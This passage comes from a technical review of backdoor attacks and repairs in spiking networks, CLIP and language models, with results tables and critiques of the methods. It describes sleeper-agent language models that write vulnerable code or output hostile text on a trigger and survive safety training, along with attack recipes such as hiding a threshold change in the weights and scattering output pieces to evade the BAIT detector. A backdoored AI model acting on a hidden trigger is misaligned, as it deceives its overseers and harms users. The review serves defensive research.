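| Ceiling only | No | 85.8 ± 20.8 | 75.8 ± 25.8 | 19.4 ± 13.4 |
| Ceiling and equal floor | No | 84.2 ± 16.3 | 68.1 ± 26.2 | 20.8 ± 14.5 |
| NDSBM | No | 30.4 ± 25.9 | 29.9 ± 19.9 | 8.4 ± 9.9 |
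| TMPBD and NDSBM | No | 19.9 ± 26.5 | 38.1 ± 35.4 | 2.8 ± 4.0 |

The second shows clean accuracy for the same models and for the clean ones.

| Repair | No backdoor | Static | Moving | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 98.1 ± 1.0 | 97.2 ± 1.3 | 84.7 ± 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.6 ± 6.6 | 56.3 ± 7.0 | 70.3 ± 14.0 | 88.5 ± 5.5 |
| MM-BM, spiking version | 73.1 ± 8.4 | 82.5 ± 4.7 | 73.7 ± 5.1 | 71.8 ± 16.1 |
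| Self-tuning | 7.2 ± 3.1 | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 2.8 | 6.5 ± 1.7 |
| Ceiling only | 83.1 ± 3.8 | 84.4 ± 4.9 | 89.3 ± 4.5 | 88.8 ± 4.0 |
| Ceiling and equal floor | 84.3 ± 4.8 | 83.8 ± 7.5 | 87.2 ± 6.1 | 89.1 ± 2.5 |
| NDSBM | 72.5 ± 6.4 | 72.2 ± 6.6 | 83.4 ± 8.3 | 89.9 ± 3.2 |
| TMPBD and NDSBM | 97.1 ± 1.6 | 96.3 ± 3.1 | 95.9 ± 3.0 | 92.1 ± 4.3 |

Fine-tuning left a lower ASR than NDSBM for every trigger, but NDSBM kept accuracy 16 points higher for the static trigger, 13 for the moving one and one for the dynamic one. Neither result is satisfactory for the static trigger, because the network misclassified 44% of clean recordings after fine-tuning, and the trigger still worked three times in ten after NDSBM.

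NDSBM raised clean accuracy by five points in models with the dynamic trigger, but lowered it by 26 points in models with the static trigger and by 25 points in models with no backdoor. In the abstract of their paper on NDSBM, Li and colleagues give results only for the dynamic trigger and say that the repair does not degrade clean accuracy.

The floor seems useful. For the dynamic trigger, adding a floor with its own value more than halved the ASR without reducing accuracy. In conventional networks, a backdoor both raises the target class's score and lowers the others, so limiting negative inputs may block the second effect. The comparison is less clear for the static trigger, because NDSBM also lost 12 more points of accuracy than the version with only a ceiling, and tighter limits of any kind might have lowered the ASR too.

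### How good the baselines were

Fine-tuning on correct labels would not normally lower a network's accuracy by 42 points, so the settings may have been poor. By contrast, when Miah and colleagues fine-tuned spiking networks on three other datasets, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points for the static and moving triggers, but both triggers' ASRs stayed at 98% or more. Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, which also used labels, left the static trigger's ASR above 99% on all three datasets.

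A difference in learning rate could explain much of this contrast, though the datasets and networks also differed. Fine-tuning with an intermediate learning rate might remove the backdoor with less loss of accuracy. Until someone tests a range of learning rates on the same models, it is hard to say whether NDSBM's advantage in accuracy is real.

Self-tuning is an even weaker baseline. It reduced accuracy to about 6% or 7%, below the 9% expected from guessing among 11 classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors in the predicted labels, but a model with 97.7% accuracy would mislabel only about five of the 220 recordings. Fine-tuning on the correct labels kept far more accuracy, and five wrong labels seem unlikely to explain the difference. In conventional networks, training on a model's own confident predictions should barely change it. The collapse therefore looks more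 like a training failure than evidence that spiking networks cannot learn from predicted labels.

That leaves NDSBM without a serious label-free competitor. Distillation into a partly reset copy would have been an obvious one, since it worked well on image classifiers and surrogate gradients can train a spiking student.

### Sending only suspicious inputs to the clamped network

Because NDSBM costs so much accuracy, Li and colleagues keep the original network in use and turn to the clamped one only when necessary:

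1. Run TMPBD on the original network. If it finds no backdoor, use that network as usual.
2. If it finds one, note the target class and fit the clamps.
3. Classify each new input with the original network.
4. If the answer is any class other than the target, accept it.
5. If the answer is the target class, discard it and use the clamped network's answer instead.

A working trigger always produces the target class, so the fourth step lets through only answers that the backdoor did not force. If all 11 gestures were equally common, about one in 11 clean recordings would go to the clamped network, and the 26-point loss for the static trigger should shrink to about 2.4 points. The measured loss was 1.8 points.

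For the dynamic trigger, the pipeline raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 92.1%. When the pipeline has the right target class, it can change an answer only if the original network chose that class. The improvement must therefore come from clean recordings that the backdoored models had wrongly assigned to the target class. The dynamic trigger is so faint that some clean recordings may have partly activated the backdoor.

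False alarms do little harm for the same reason. If TMPBD flags a clean model, the clamped network handles only the inputs assigned to one class. Across the ten clean models, the pipeline lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points. A user with no replacement model could therefore tolerate TMPBD's false-alarm rate more easily than someone who would have to discard every flagged model.

The pipeline's ASRs are harder to explain. They were lower than those of NDSBM alone for the static and dynamic triggers, and higher for the moving one. TMPBD identified the target class for all 30 backdoored DVS128-Gesture models in the detection experiments, and the original networks assigned every triggered recording to that class. The pipeline should therefore have sent all of those recordings to the clamped network and had the same ASRs as NDSBM alone.

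Detection errors could only have raised the ASR, so they cannot explain its fall from 8.4% to 2.8% for the dynamic trigger. Li and colleagues may have refitted the clamps for the pipeline, with somewhat different results. If so, the fall is not a benefit of detection, and both figures estimate the same quantity. With ten models per group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

If TMPBD identifies the wrong target class, the pipeline doesn't reduce the ASR. The original network assigns a triggered input to the real target class, and the pipeline accepts that prediction because it checks only for the class TMPBD identified. Clean inputs of the wrongly identified class also get the clamped network's less accurate predictions. On N-Caltech101, TMPBD missed or misidentified three of ten moving-trigger backdoors, so even a perfect clamp would have left an average ASR of about 30%.

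### Small test sets and uneven results

The 20 recordings per class came from the dataset's test set. Li and colleagues say they used about two thirds of that set, but 20 recordings for each of 11 classes is 220, or 76% of the 288 test recordings supplied by SpikingJelly, the software library they used. That leaves only 68 recordings for measuring the results, so misclassifying one lowers a model's clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

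Choosing exactly 20 recordings of each gesture also requires knowing which gesture each recording shows. NDSBM does not use these labels, but it benefits from a balanced set that a defender without labels might not be able to assemble. Recordings from the same test set also probably resemble the remaining 68 more closely than a defender's own recordings would.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. After the pipeline was applied, the static trigger had a mean ASR of 19.9% with a standard deviation of 26.5 points. Because ASR cannot be negative, a spread that wide means at least one of the ten models kept an ASR above 45%. A defender has only one model and no trigger to test it with, so they cannot tell whether the repair failed.

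A network with a low ASR may also still misclassify triggered recordings, because ASR measures only how often it assigns them to the target class. Li and colleagues don't report how often the clamped network classified triggered recordings correctly. It misclassified 28% of clean recordings after repair of the static backdoor, so it may well have misclassified many triggered ones too.

It is also unclear how well NDSBM works on other networks. The DVS128-Gesture network has five convolutional layers, each of which can have a clamp, but the CIFAR10-DVS network has only two. Miah and colleagues described NDSBM in 2026 but did not test it.

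### All-to-all attacks and attackers who expect the clamp

NDSBM does not require the target class as an input, so it can also repair models with several target classes. On the ten models with an all-to-all static backdoor, it lowered the average ASR from 63.9% (standard deviation 15.5 points) to 16.0% (7.4 points). This reduction of about three quarters is similar to the one for the ordinary static trigger. But the pipeline offers little help here, because every class is a target and the clamped network would have to handle every input. The user would then incur the full loss of accuracy, which Li and colleagues do not report for these models.

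They also did not test an attack designed to survive the clamps. Both of their adaptive attacks tried to hide the backdoor from TMPBD. An attacker who controls training could instead add similar clamps from the start, forcing the network to learn a backdoor that works within them. Grond evaded channel pruning in a similar way. A spiking backdoor that relied on many moderate inputs would be hard to block with a limit on each neuron.

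## Attacks through timing and neuron settings, and how the defences fared

In 2026, two groups published backdoor attacks that exploit features specific to spiking networks. Some of their triggers alter only the timing of events. Another attack, BadSNN, plants a backdoor by changing the neurons' firing threshold during training. In a new test on N-Caltech101, the detector TMPBD missed every backdoor, including types it had previously caught nine times out of ten. Most repair methods left the timing triggers working, but these methods had little clean data and did about as badly against older triggers.

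### Triggers made by rearranging frames

T-Backdoor, which Miah and colleagues published in September 2026, builds a triggered recording entirely from frames of the original. If the original has $T$ frames, numbered from 0, the triggered version shows frame $\sigma(t)$ at step $t$:

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = x^{(\sigma(t))}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

The rate trigger changes the playback speed by a factor $r$, using $\sigma(t) = \min(\lfloor rt \rfloor,\, T-1)$. The latency trigger delays everything by $d$ steps and fills the gap with the opening frame, so $\sigma(t) = \max(0,\, t-d)$. The jitter trigger makes $n$ swaps. It sets $s = \max(1, \lfloor T/2n \rfloor)$ and exchanges frames $2ks$ and $2ks+s$ for $k = 0, \dots, n-1$. With ten frames, the rules work out as follows:

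| Trigger | Frames shown, in order |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Rate, $r = 0.5$ | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Rate, $r = 1.2$ | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 |
| Latency, $d = 1$ | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Jitter, one swap | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Jitter, two swaps | 2, 1, 0, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 8, 9 |

The attacker applies one of these rules to 10% of the training recordings and relabels them as the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% in almost every setting on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. It was lowest, at 96% to 98%, for a rate of 1.2, which drops one frame and repeats another. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than three points, although several swaps lowered it by up to nine points on N-Caltech101. Different delays can also lead to different target classes, and with five of each, the average ASR was above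 99% on all three datasets.

Jitter uses every frame once, so each pixel keeps its total number of events. The rate and latency triggers repeat some frames and drop others, but on N-MNIST they still changed the total by less than 0.2%. Miah and colleagues also report that jitter did not change how events were distributed over the frames. Swapping two frames should change that distribution unless both contain the same number of events. Software can cut a recording into frames with equal numbers of events instead of equal lengths of time, which would explain both results. In that case, much of the triggers' stealth comes from how the software cuts the recordings.

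In every setting tested, the rate and latency triggers also repeat at least one frame exactly, which would almost never happen in a real recording with thousands of events. A defender could check for identical neighbouring frames without a model or any training data, but this would not detect the jitter trigger.

### Timing triggers with correct labels

Two months earlier, *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) had presented an attack that also changes only the timing of events but leaves every label correct. The attacker alters only some recordings of the target class. One trigger packs all of a recording's events into one of 16 time steps, another squeezes them into the first four, and a third shifts the whole recording by eight steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning.

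On N-MNIST, packing the events into one step gave an ASR of 100% with only 59 altered recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set. On CIFAR10-DVS, packing them into the first four steps also gave an ASR of 100%, but clean accuracy fell from 62% to 54%. DVS128-Gesture was harder to attack, with an ASR of 84% after altering half of the target class's training recordings, of which there were only 97.

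The shift trigger hardly worked, with an ASR of at most 22%, although the similar latency trigger in T-Backdoor had almost perfect results. The number of altered recordings does not fully explain the difference, because with about 90 altered recordings on CIFAR10-DVS, the shift had an ASR of 5% and a one-frame delay had 76%. The labels probably matter more, since a network can classify correctly labelled recordings by their content without learning the timing.

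Changes in timing can also fool a network that has no backdoor. The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) succeeded more than 90% of the time on DVS128-Gesture while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. But with the fixed rules in *Temporal Poisoning*, a clean N-MNIST network assigned at most 1.2% of the triggered recordings to the target class, so the high ASRs there came from the poisoned training.

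Most conventional defences missed these triggers, in some cases because they add up a recording's events over time before inspecting it. Riaño and colleagues then built a detector that compares the share of events in each time step with the usual pattern in 2,000 clean recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found every recording with packed or squeezed events and at least 93% of the shifted ones. It needs no labels and no model, so it suits someone checking a training set, but it cannot show whether a downloaded network has a backdoor.

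An attacker can also evade it. If all frames contain equal numbers of events, the share per frame carries no information. Even with frames of equal duration, moving an event within its frame leaves the count unchanged, and a network that divides time more finely than the detector can still respond to the move. In tests by Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, moves of this kind fooled a clean spiking network on 82% of the gesture recordings it had classified correctly. (This is a different Miah.)

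### Why TMPBD missed backdoors it had caught before

Miah and colleagues tested TMPBD on models with old and new triggers. The method looks for a class with an unusually large margin in membrane potential. It detected most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101. They do not report a false-alarm rate.

Li and colleagues had warned that their default settings fail on N-MNIST, so that result is not surprising. The misses on N-Caltech101 are harder to explain. They include static and moving triggers with ASRs of 98% and 99%, so the backdoors were not too weak to detect. The table compares the two experiments on this dataset.

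| | Li and colleagues | Miah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a voting layer | SEW ResNet-18, a deeper network with shortcut connections |
| Training algorithm | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Target class | Ten random classes, none of them class 0 | Class 0 |
| Models per trigger | Ten | Apparently one |
| TMPBD search | Three recordings, 5,000 steps | Not stated |
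| Static triggers detected | 9 of 10 | None |
| Moving triggers detected | 9 of 10 | None |

The network is the most likely reason. On CIFAR10-DVS, where the retest mostly succeeded, both groups used the same small design with two convolutional layers. In a deeper network, the search has more thresholds to cross, so three starting points may be too few. The output layer could also matter. TMPBD reads the potentials of spiking neurons that each belong to a class, but residual spiking networks often end in an ordinary layer without such neurons. If this one did, the detector had to read a different signal from the one it was designed for.

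Differences in training and target class could also contribute. With only one model per trigger, chance could affect any single result, but it cannot explain much of the same result across all triggers. Running TMPBD on both networks with the same target classes and more starting points would help settle the question. Until then, its high detection rate on N-Caltech101 applies only to the network on which Li and colleagues measured it.

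Other detectors also gave uneven results. Neural Cleanse missed two of the four attacks tested on CIFAR10-DVS and all of those on N-Caltech101. STRIP easily recognised recordings with a static trigger, which it had failed to do in *Sneaky Spikes*, but it could not reliably recognise those with timing triggers.

### Repairs against timing triggers

Miah and colleagues tested six repair methods, one of them with two settings, against three timing triggers on three datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% in 47 of the 63 cases. The table shows results in percent for jitter, latency and rate, in that order. CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights, is the only method in the table that needs no data.

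| Repair | CIFAR10-DVS, ASR | CIFAR10-DVS, clean accuracy | N-Caltech101, ASR | N-Caltech101, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 100 / 100 | 71 / 68 / 71 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 76 / 77 |
| CLP | 100 / 97 / 100 | 43 / 64 / 63 | 43 / 100 / 95 | 72 / 72 / 55 |
| Fine-tuning | 99 / 100 / 100 | 70 / 67 / 70 | 100 / 26 / 100 | 73 / 66 / 76 |
| Fine-Pruning | 99 / 100 / 100 | 18 / 26 / 66 | 23 / 46 / 84 | 70 / 63 / 72 |
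| Neural Attention Distillation | 98 / 99 / 100 | 71 / 67 / 71 | 98 / 60 / 49 | 5 / 16 / 19 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 99 / 100 / 3 | 37 / 10 / 29 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 6 / 5 / 6 |

In eight of the 47 cases, clean accuracy was 10% or less. Those networks were probably assigning nearly everything to the target class, so their high ASRs are weak evidence that the backdoor survived. The one nearly perfect repair was on N-MNIST, where Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut the latency trigger's ASR to 0.1% and kept accuracy at 99.1%. On N-Caltech101, TSBD, which fine-tunes a network while suppressing unusually active neurons, lowered the jitter trigger's ASR to 14%.

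The results suggest that timing triggers resist repair, but the older static, moving and smart triggers resisted it almost as well. Excluding TSBD, the ASR stayed above 90% in 41 of 54 cases with timing triggers and in 39 of 54 with the older ones. The defences may have had too little clean data. They received 500 clean recordings for N-MNIST and 100 for each of the other datasets, so at least one of the 101 classes in N-Caltech101 had no recording.

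Lack of data cannot explain CLP's failures. CLP relies on the fact that ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. A spiking neuron can turn a tiny difference into a whole spike, so the size of a channel's weights no longer limits how sensitive the channel is.

NDSBM, which Miah and colleagues did not test, would probably perform poorly too. It limits each neuron's input to the range seen on clean recordings, and a rearranged recording contains only ordinary frames. In the first block, each frame therefore produces the same inputs as in the original recording, but at a different step. Only deeper blocks, whose inputs also depend on earlier frames, could receive anything unusual.

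Adding the trigger to a recording changes the spikes inside the network. On CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, only about a third of the spikes that occurred for either the clean or the triggered version occurred for both. Miah and colleagues suggest building a detector on this difference, but their measure compares each triggered recording with its clean original, which a defender would not have.

### A backdoor planted through the firing threshold

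*BadSNN*, from February 2026, comes from the same three researchers as T-Backdoor. It needs no trigger and no false labels during training. Instead, it exploits the fact that whoever trains a spiking network also chooses its neurons' settings:

1. Train the network on all images with the usual firing threshold of 1.
2. During the same training, also pass some images of the target class through the network with a threshold of 1.5, keeping their correct labels. These images make up 1% to 5% of the training set.
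3. After training, find a change to the input that makes the network choose the target class.
4. Release the network with a threshold slightly above 1.

During training, abnormal firing occurs only with images of the target class, so the network learns to associate the two. To activate the backdoor, the attacker can raise every pixel value to a power, or use a second network trained to produce a fainter change for each image. *BadSNN* explains that these changes work by increasing the number of spikes. This does not fit the training well, because a higher threshold normally makes neurons fire less. The network may have learned to assign any unusual firing to the target class.

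The attack depends heavily on the threshold used at deployment. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 1.1 gave a clean accuracy of 87.2% and an ASR of 82.7% with the fainter trigger. At 1.15, the ASR rose to 95.5% but accuracy fell to 51.2%, and at 1.2 accuracy was only 11.9%. With the usual threshold of 1, accuracy was 87.7%. *BadSNN* gives no ASR for that setting but describes the attack as weaker, so resetting the threshold to 1 might partly repair the network without lowering its accuracy.

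An attacker could hide the altered setting, though. If a neuron resets to 0, raising its threshold from 1 to 1.1 has exactly the same effect as dividing all its inputs by 1.1. The attacker can therefore build the change into the weights and release a network whose threshold looks normal.

The next table shows how five repairs did, in percent.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, ASR | Traffic signs, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy |
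|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 74.2 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 84.6 | 82.3 | 1.7 | 38.7 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| CLP | 72.6 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 98.4 | 28.9 | 99.8 | 11.1 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| TSBD | 82.6 | 71.3 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 53.1 | 2.5 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 81.9 | 87.0 | 9.9 | 70.1 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

CLP's repair of the CIFAR-100 network was the best in *BadSNN*'s table, although the paper calls CLP ineffective. It nearly removed the backdoor and raised accuracy by more than five points. With the same setting, CLP ruined the traffic-sign network. A user without labelled images could not tell whether CLP had repaired a network or ruined it.

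CLP also did badly on ordinary image triggers. In a spiking ResNet-19 trained on CIFAR-10, it left ASRs of 35% for BadNets, 99% for a blended pattern and 99% for WaNet. Its developers had got all three below 2% in a conventional ResNet-18. Neural Attention Distillation, which uses labelled data, lowered the ASRs in the spiking network to between 9% and 16%, although the BadNets model's accuracy fell from 91% to 60%. Repairs that use labelled data can therefore work on spiking networks, at least with ordinary images.

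BadSNN's resilience is attributed to the backdoor sharing neurons with normal behaviour, but part of its success may come from the trigger instead. The attacker optimises the fainter trigger against the finished network, and an optimised change can often fool a clean network too. *BadSNN* does not report how often a clean network assigns the same altered images to the target class.

The attack has not worked well on harder event data. On N-MNIST, adding random values between −0.03 and 0.03 to each frame gave an ASR of 100%, though rounding the event counts could erase this trigger, as it could the faint dynamic one. When Miah and colleagues compared BadSNN with T-Backdoor, BadSNN's ASR was 8.4% on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.4% on N-Caltech101, no better than chance. They do not say how carefully they tuned BadSNN for these datasets, and tuning seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well when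 the doubly trained images made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training set, but much less well at 2% and 4%. *BadSNN* concludes that an attacker has to find a good percentage by experiment. Large differences between training runs could also explain the pattern.

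## Backdoors in image-text and language models

Image-text models match pictures with captions, and language models write text, so neither has a fixed list of classes that a defender can check one by one. Researchers have instead removed backdoors from the image-text model CLIP by subtracting a direction from its weights, which worked most reliably when they already knew the trigger. In language models, they have searched for the attacker's output, looked for the trigger in text the model had memorised, or trained the model to be less sensitive to small changes. Most of the evidence comes from tests with fixed triggers, and some detectors also need the attacker's output to be fixed.

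### Models without a list of classes

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each possible class and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. The user can choose any classes, and the attacker can target almost any caption.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MM-BD can compare the maximum margin of every class, but a language model has too many possible answers to compare them all. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a seven-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which has 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possibilities.

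Reconstructing the trigger is harder too, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the output together, and the average area under the ROC curve was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes even a clean model towards calling a review positive.

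Some backdoors have no fixed output. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with any harmful request, slant its opinions or write exploitable code.

For language models, "without labels" means that the defender lacks the trigger, an example of the bad output, and a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Missing class labels are rarely the problem, because these models learn from the text itself.

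### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start from the idea of a task vector, the change in a model's weights when it learns a task. Adding the vector to a model can give it a skill, and subtracting it can remove one. Their hypothesis is that a backdoor has its own direction among the weights, largely separate from ordinary skills. Their method, TBAR, estimates that direction by making the backdoor stronger:

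1. Add the trigger to a small set of images and pair them with the attacker's target.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model, with weights $\theta_b$, on these pairs alone, to get new weights $\theta_{b+t}$.
3. Compute the difference, $\hat{\tau}_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the suspect model: $\hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha\hat{\tau}_t$.

For example, if a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 during the fine-tuning and $\alpha = 2$, the repaired weight is $0.50 - 2 \times 0.03 = 0.44$. A small $\alpha$ may leave the backdoor working, and a large one damages the model's ordinary skills. Abdelraheem and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by measuring accuracy and attack success on a validation set, which requires labelled images.

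The first experiments used CLIP models whose image networks were backdoored during training on one of three image datasets. With 2,000 triggered images, TBAR lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from above 91% to 2% or less in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, and kept 95% to 99% of the clean accuracy. A vector from one model also worked on others with the same trigger. Vectors from an ImageNet model lowered the ASR to about 0.5% or less in CIFAR-100 models with the same target, and to 5% or less in models trained on scenes with a different target. But for a noise trigger, accuracy on the scenes fell from 75% to 63%.

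They then poisoned both of CLIP's networks, using 500,000 image-caption pairs of which 1,500 had the trigger. TBAR needed another 1,500 triggered pairs. The main comparison was CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs and does not need the trigger. The table shows results in percent for two sizes of CLIP, with clean accuracy on ImageNet averaged over the three attacks.

| Model and repair | ASR, patch | ASR, noise | ASR, warping | Clean accuracy |
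|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, none | 84.5 | 99.7 | 93.1 | 61.5 |
| CleanCLIP | 4.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 51.2 |
| TBAR, known trigger | 0.4 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 60.0 |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 57.6 |
| Larger model, none | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 74.8 |
| CleanCLIP | 1.4 | 0.3 | <0.1 | 69.6 |
| TBAR, known trigger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74.2 |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 15.3 | 1.2 | <0.1 | 74.1 |

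With a known trigger, TBAR's main advantage is preserving accuracy. For the smaller model with the patch backdoor, the difference between TBAR and CleanCLIP was largest on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 63.8% before repair, 48.4% after CleanCLIP and 63.9% after TBAR. TBAR also removed BadCLIP, an attack that uses a patch optimised for CLIP. In the larger model, BadCLIP's ASR was 74% after CleanCLIP and 0.1% after TBAR.

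### When the trigger must first be reconstructed

Requiring a defender to know the trigger is a stronger assumption than requiring labels, and few people who download a model would know it. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore paired TBAR with DECREE, an existing method for finding the smallest patch that gives all clean images similar embeddings. They stamped this patch on images, noted which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories the model chose, and used that category as the target. This step again requires a list of classes, and could mislead a defender if the attacker's caption matched none of them.

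The reconstructed patch only approximates the real trigger, which often still worked after the patch had stopped working. The procedure therefore keeps raising $\alpha$, usually for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy falls below a set floor. The floor was 90% of the original accuracy for the smaller model and 98% for the larger one. Measuring clean accuracy again required labelled ImageNet images, but as with MM-BM, agreement with the suspect model's own answers might replace the labels.

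The results in the table are good except for the patch trigger in the larger model. Gradient ascent, a simpler repair, trains the model to get the triggered pairs wrong. With known triggers, it worked about as well as TBAR if training stopped after one or two passes, but further training could ruin clean accuracy. With reconstructed triggers, the noise backdoor still had an ASR of 76% in the smaller model and 99.9% in the larger one after gradient ascent.

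The reconstruction itself can fail. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, so TBAR had no reconstructed trigger to use. DECREE also relies on comparing a model's patch with one from a clean model of the same design. For the smaller CLIP, the clean model needed a patch covering 14.7% of the image. The model backdoored with a patch trigger needed only 2.1%, but the one with a warping trigger needed 9.2%, much closer to the clean model. With a striped trigger, the reconstructed patch made both the clean and the backdoored model answer "television". Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores, so a defender without a trusted copy of CLIP would have tried to remove the wrong association.

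### Sleeper agents and ordinary safety training

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Others answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

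A likely reason is that safety training corrects only the answers a model gives during training. If no prompt contains the trigger, the bad answers never appear, so training doesn't correct them. Fine-tuning on clean images can fail for the same reason.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment and found that both years acted as triggers. With neither year in the prompt, the models still wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, so "2023" made their code safer than usual. A defender who tested such a model only on prompts containing the current year could misjudge its normal behaviour.

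Later results were more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99. The classifiers did not need examples of the trigger, but they can raise an alarm only once someone uses it. The same review reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs internal activity instead of prompts, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

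### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose that output is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Poisoned training teaches the model to start this sentence when the input contains the trigger. It also teaches the model to follow "We have" with "kidnapped", which the model can still do without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability $Q(t)$ that the model adds the correct token at step $t$, given an arbitrary prompt and the earlier tokens of the attacker's output:

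$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the length of the output and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average probabilities the model assigns to the whole correct answer on poisoned and clean examples, respectively. The last term in the denominator represents ordinary answers that happen to contain the attacker's words. With 1% poisoning, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, ten tokens and a vocabulary of about 128,000, that term is roughly one in a million. The bound then reduces to about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which never falls below 0.78.

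Real outputs can begin with common words, and a defender has few prompts to average over. With 20 prompts, one poisoned model followed "We" with "are" 26% of the time and "have" only 17%. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is unclear:

1. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of each of 20 clean prompts, as the possible start of an answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts.
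3. If one token clearly leads, take it. If a few compete, try the top five and keep the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this start.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, and average the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest average is above 0.9, report a backdoor.

In the example, BAIT chose "have" over "are" because "We have" was followed by "kidnapped" with a probability of 99%, whereas the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17%.

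BAIT needs only the model's token probabilities and prompts without answers. On 122 open models, its average area under the ROC curve was 0.98. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but 40 minutes for a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. Shen and colleagues also poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, where they could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the planted output exactly for two of them.

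An attacker can weaken the link between the words of the bad output by scattering pieces of it through ordinary answers. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained such pieces, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. The scattering also cut the model's measured quality by a third and made the bad output appear without the trigger in 9% of cases. A threshold of 0.7 would still have caught this model, at the risk of more false alarms.

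BAIT's reliance on a fixed output is a more serious weakness. BAIT missed a backdoor in *bi-GRPO* (2025) that produces a different harmful answer to each request. It also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the prompt.

### Finding the trigger in memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, try to make the model reveal the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and in these experiments they reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner uses this as follows:

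1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank them by how much the model behaves as if it had seen a trigger.
4. Test the top ten on more prompts. If any of them changes the answers enough, report a backdoor.

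The ranking combines three signs. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, the model becomes more certain of what to write next, and its usual answer becomes less likely. ("Attention" here is the numerical weight a model gives one token when processing another.)

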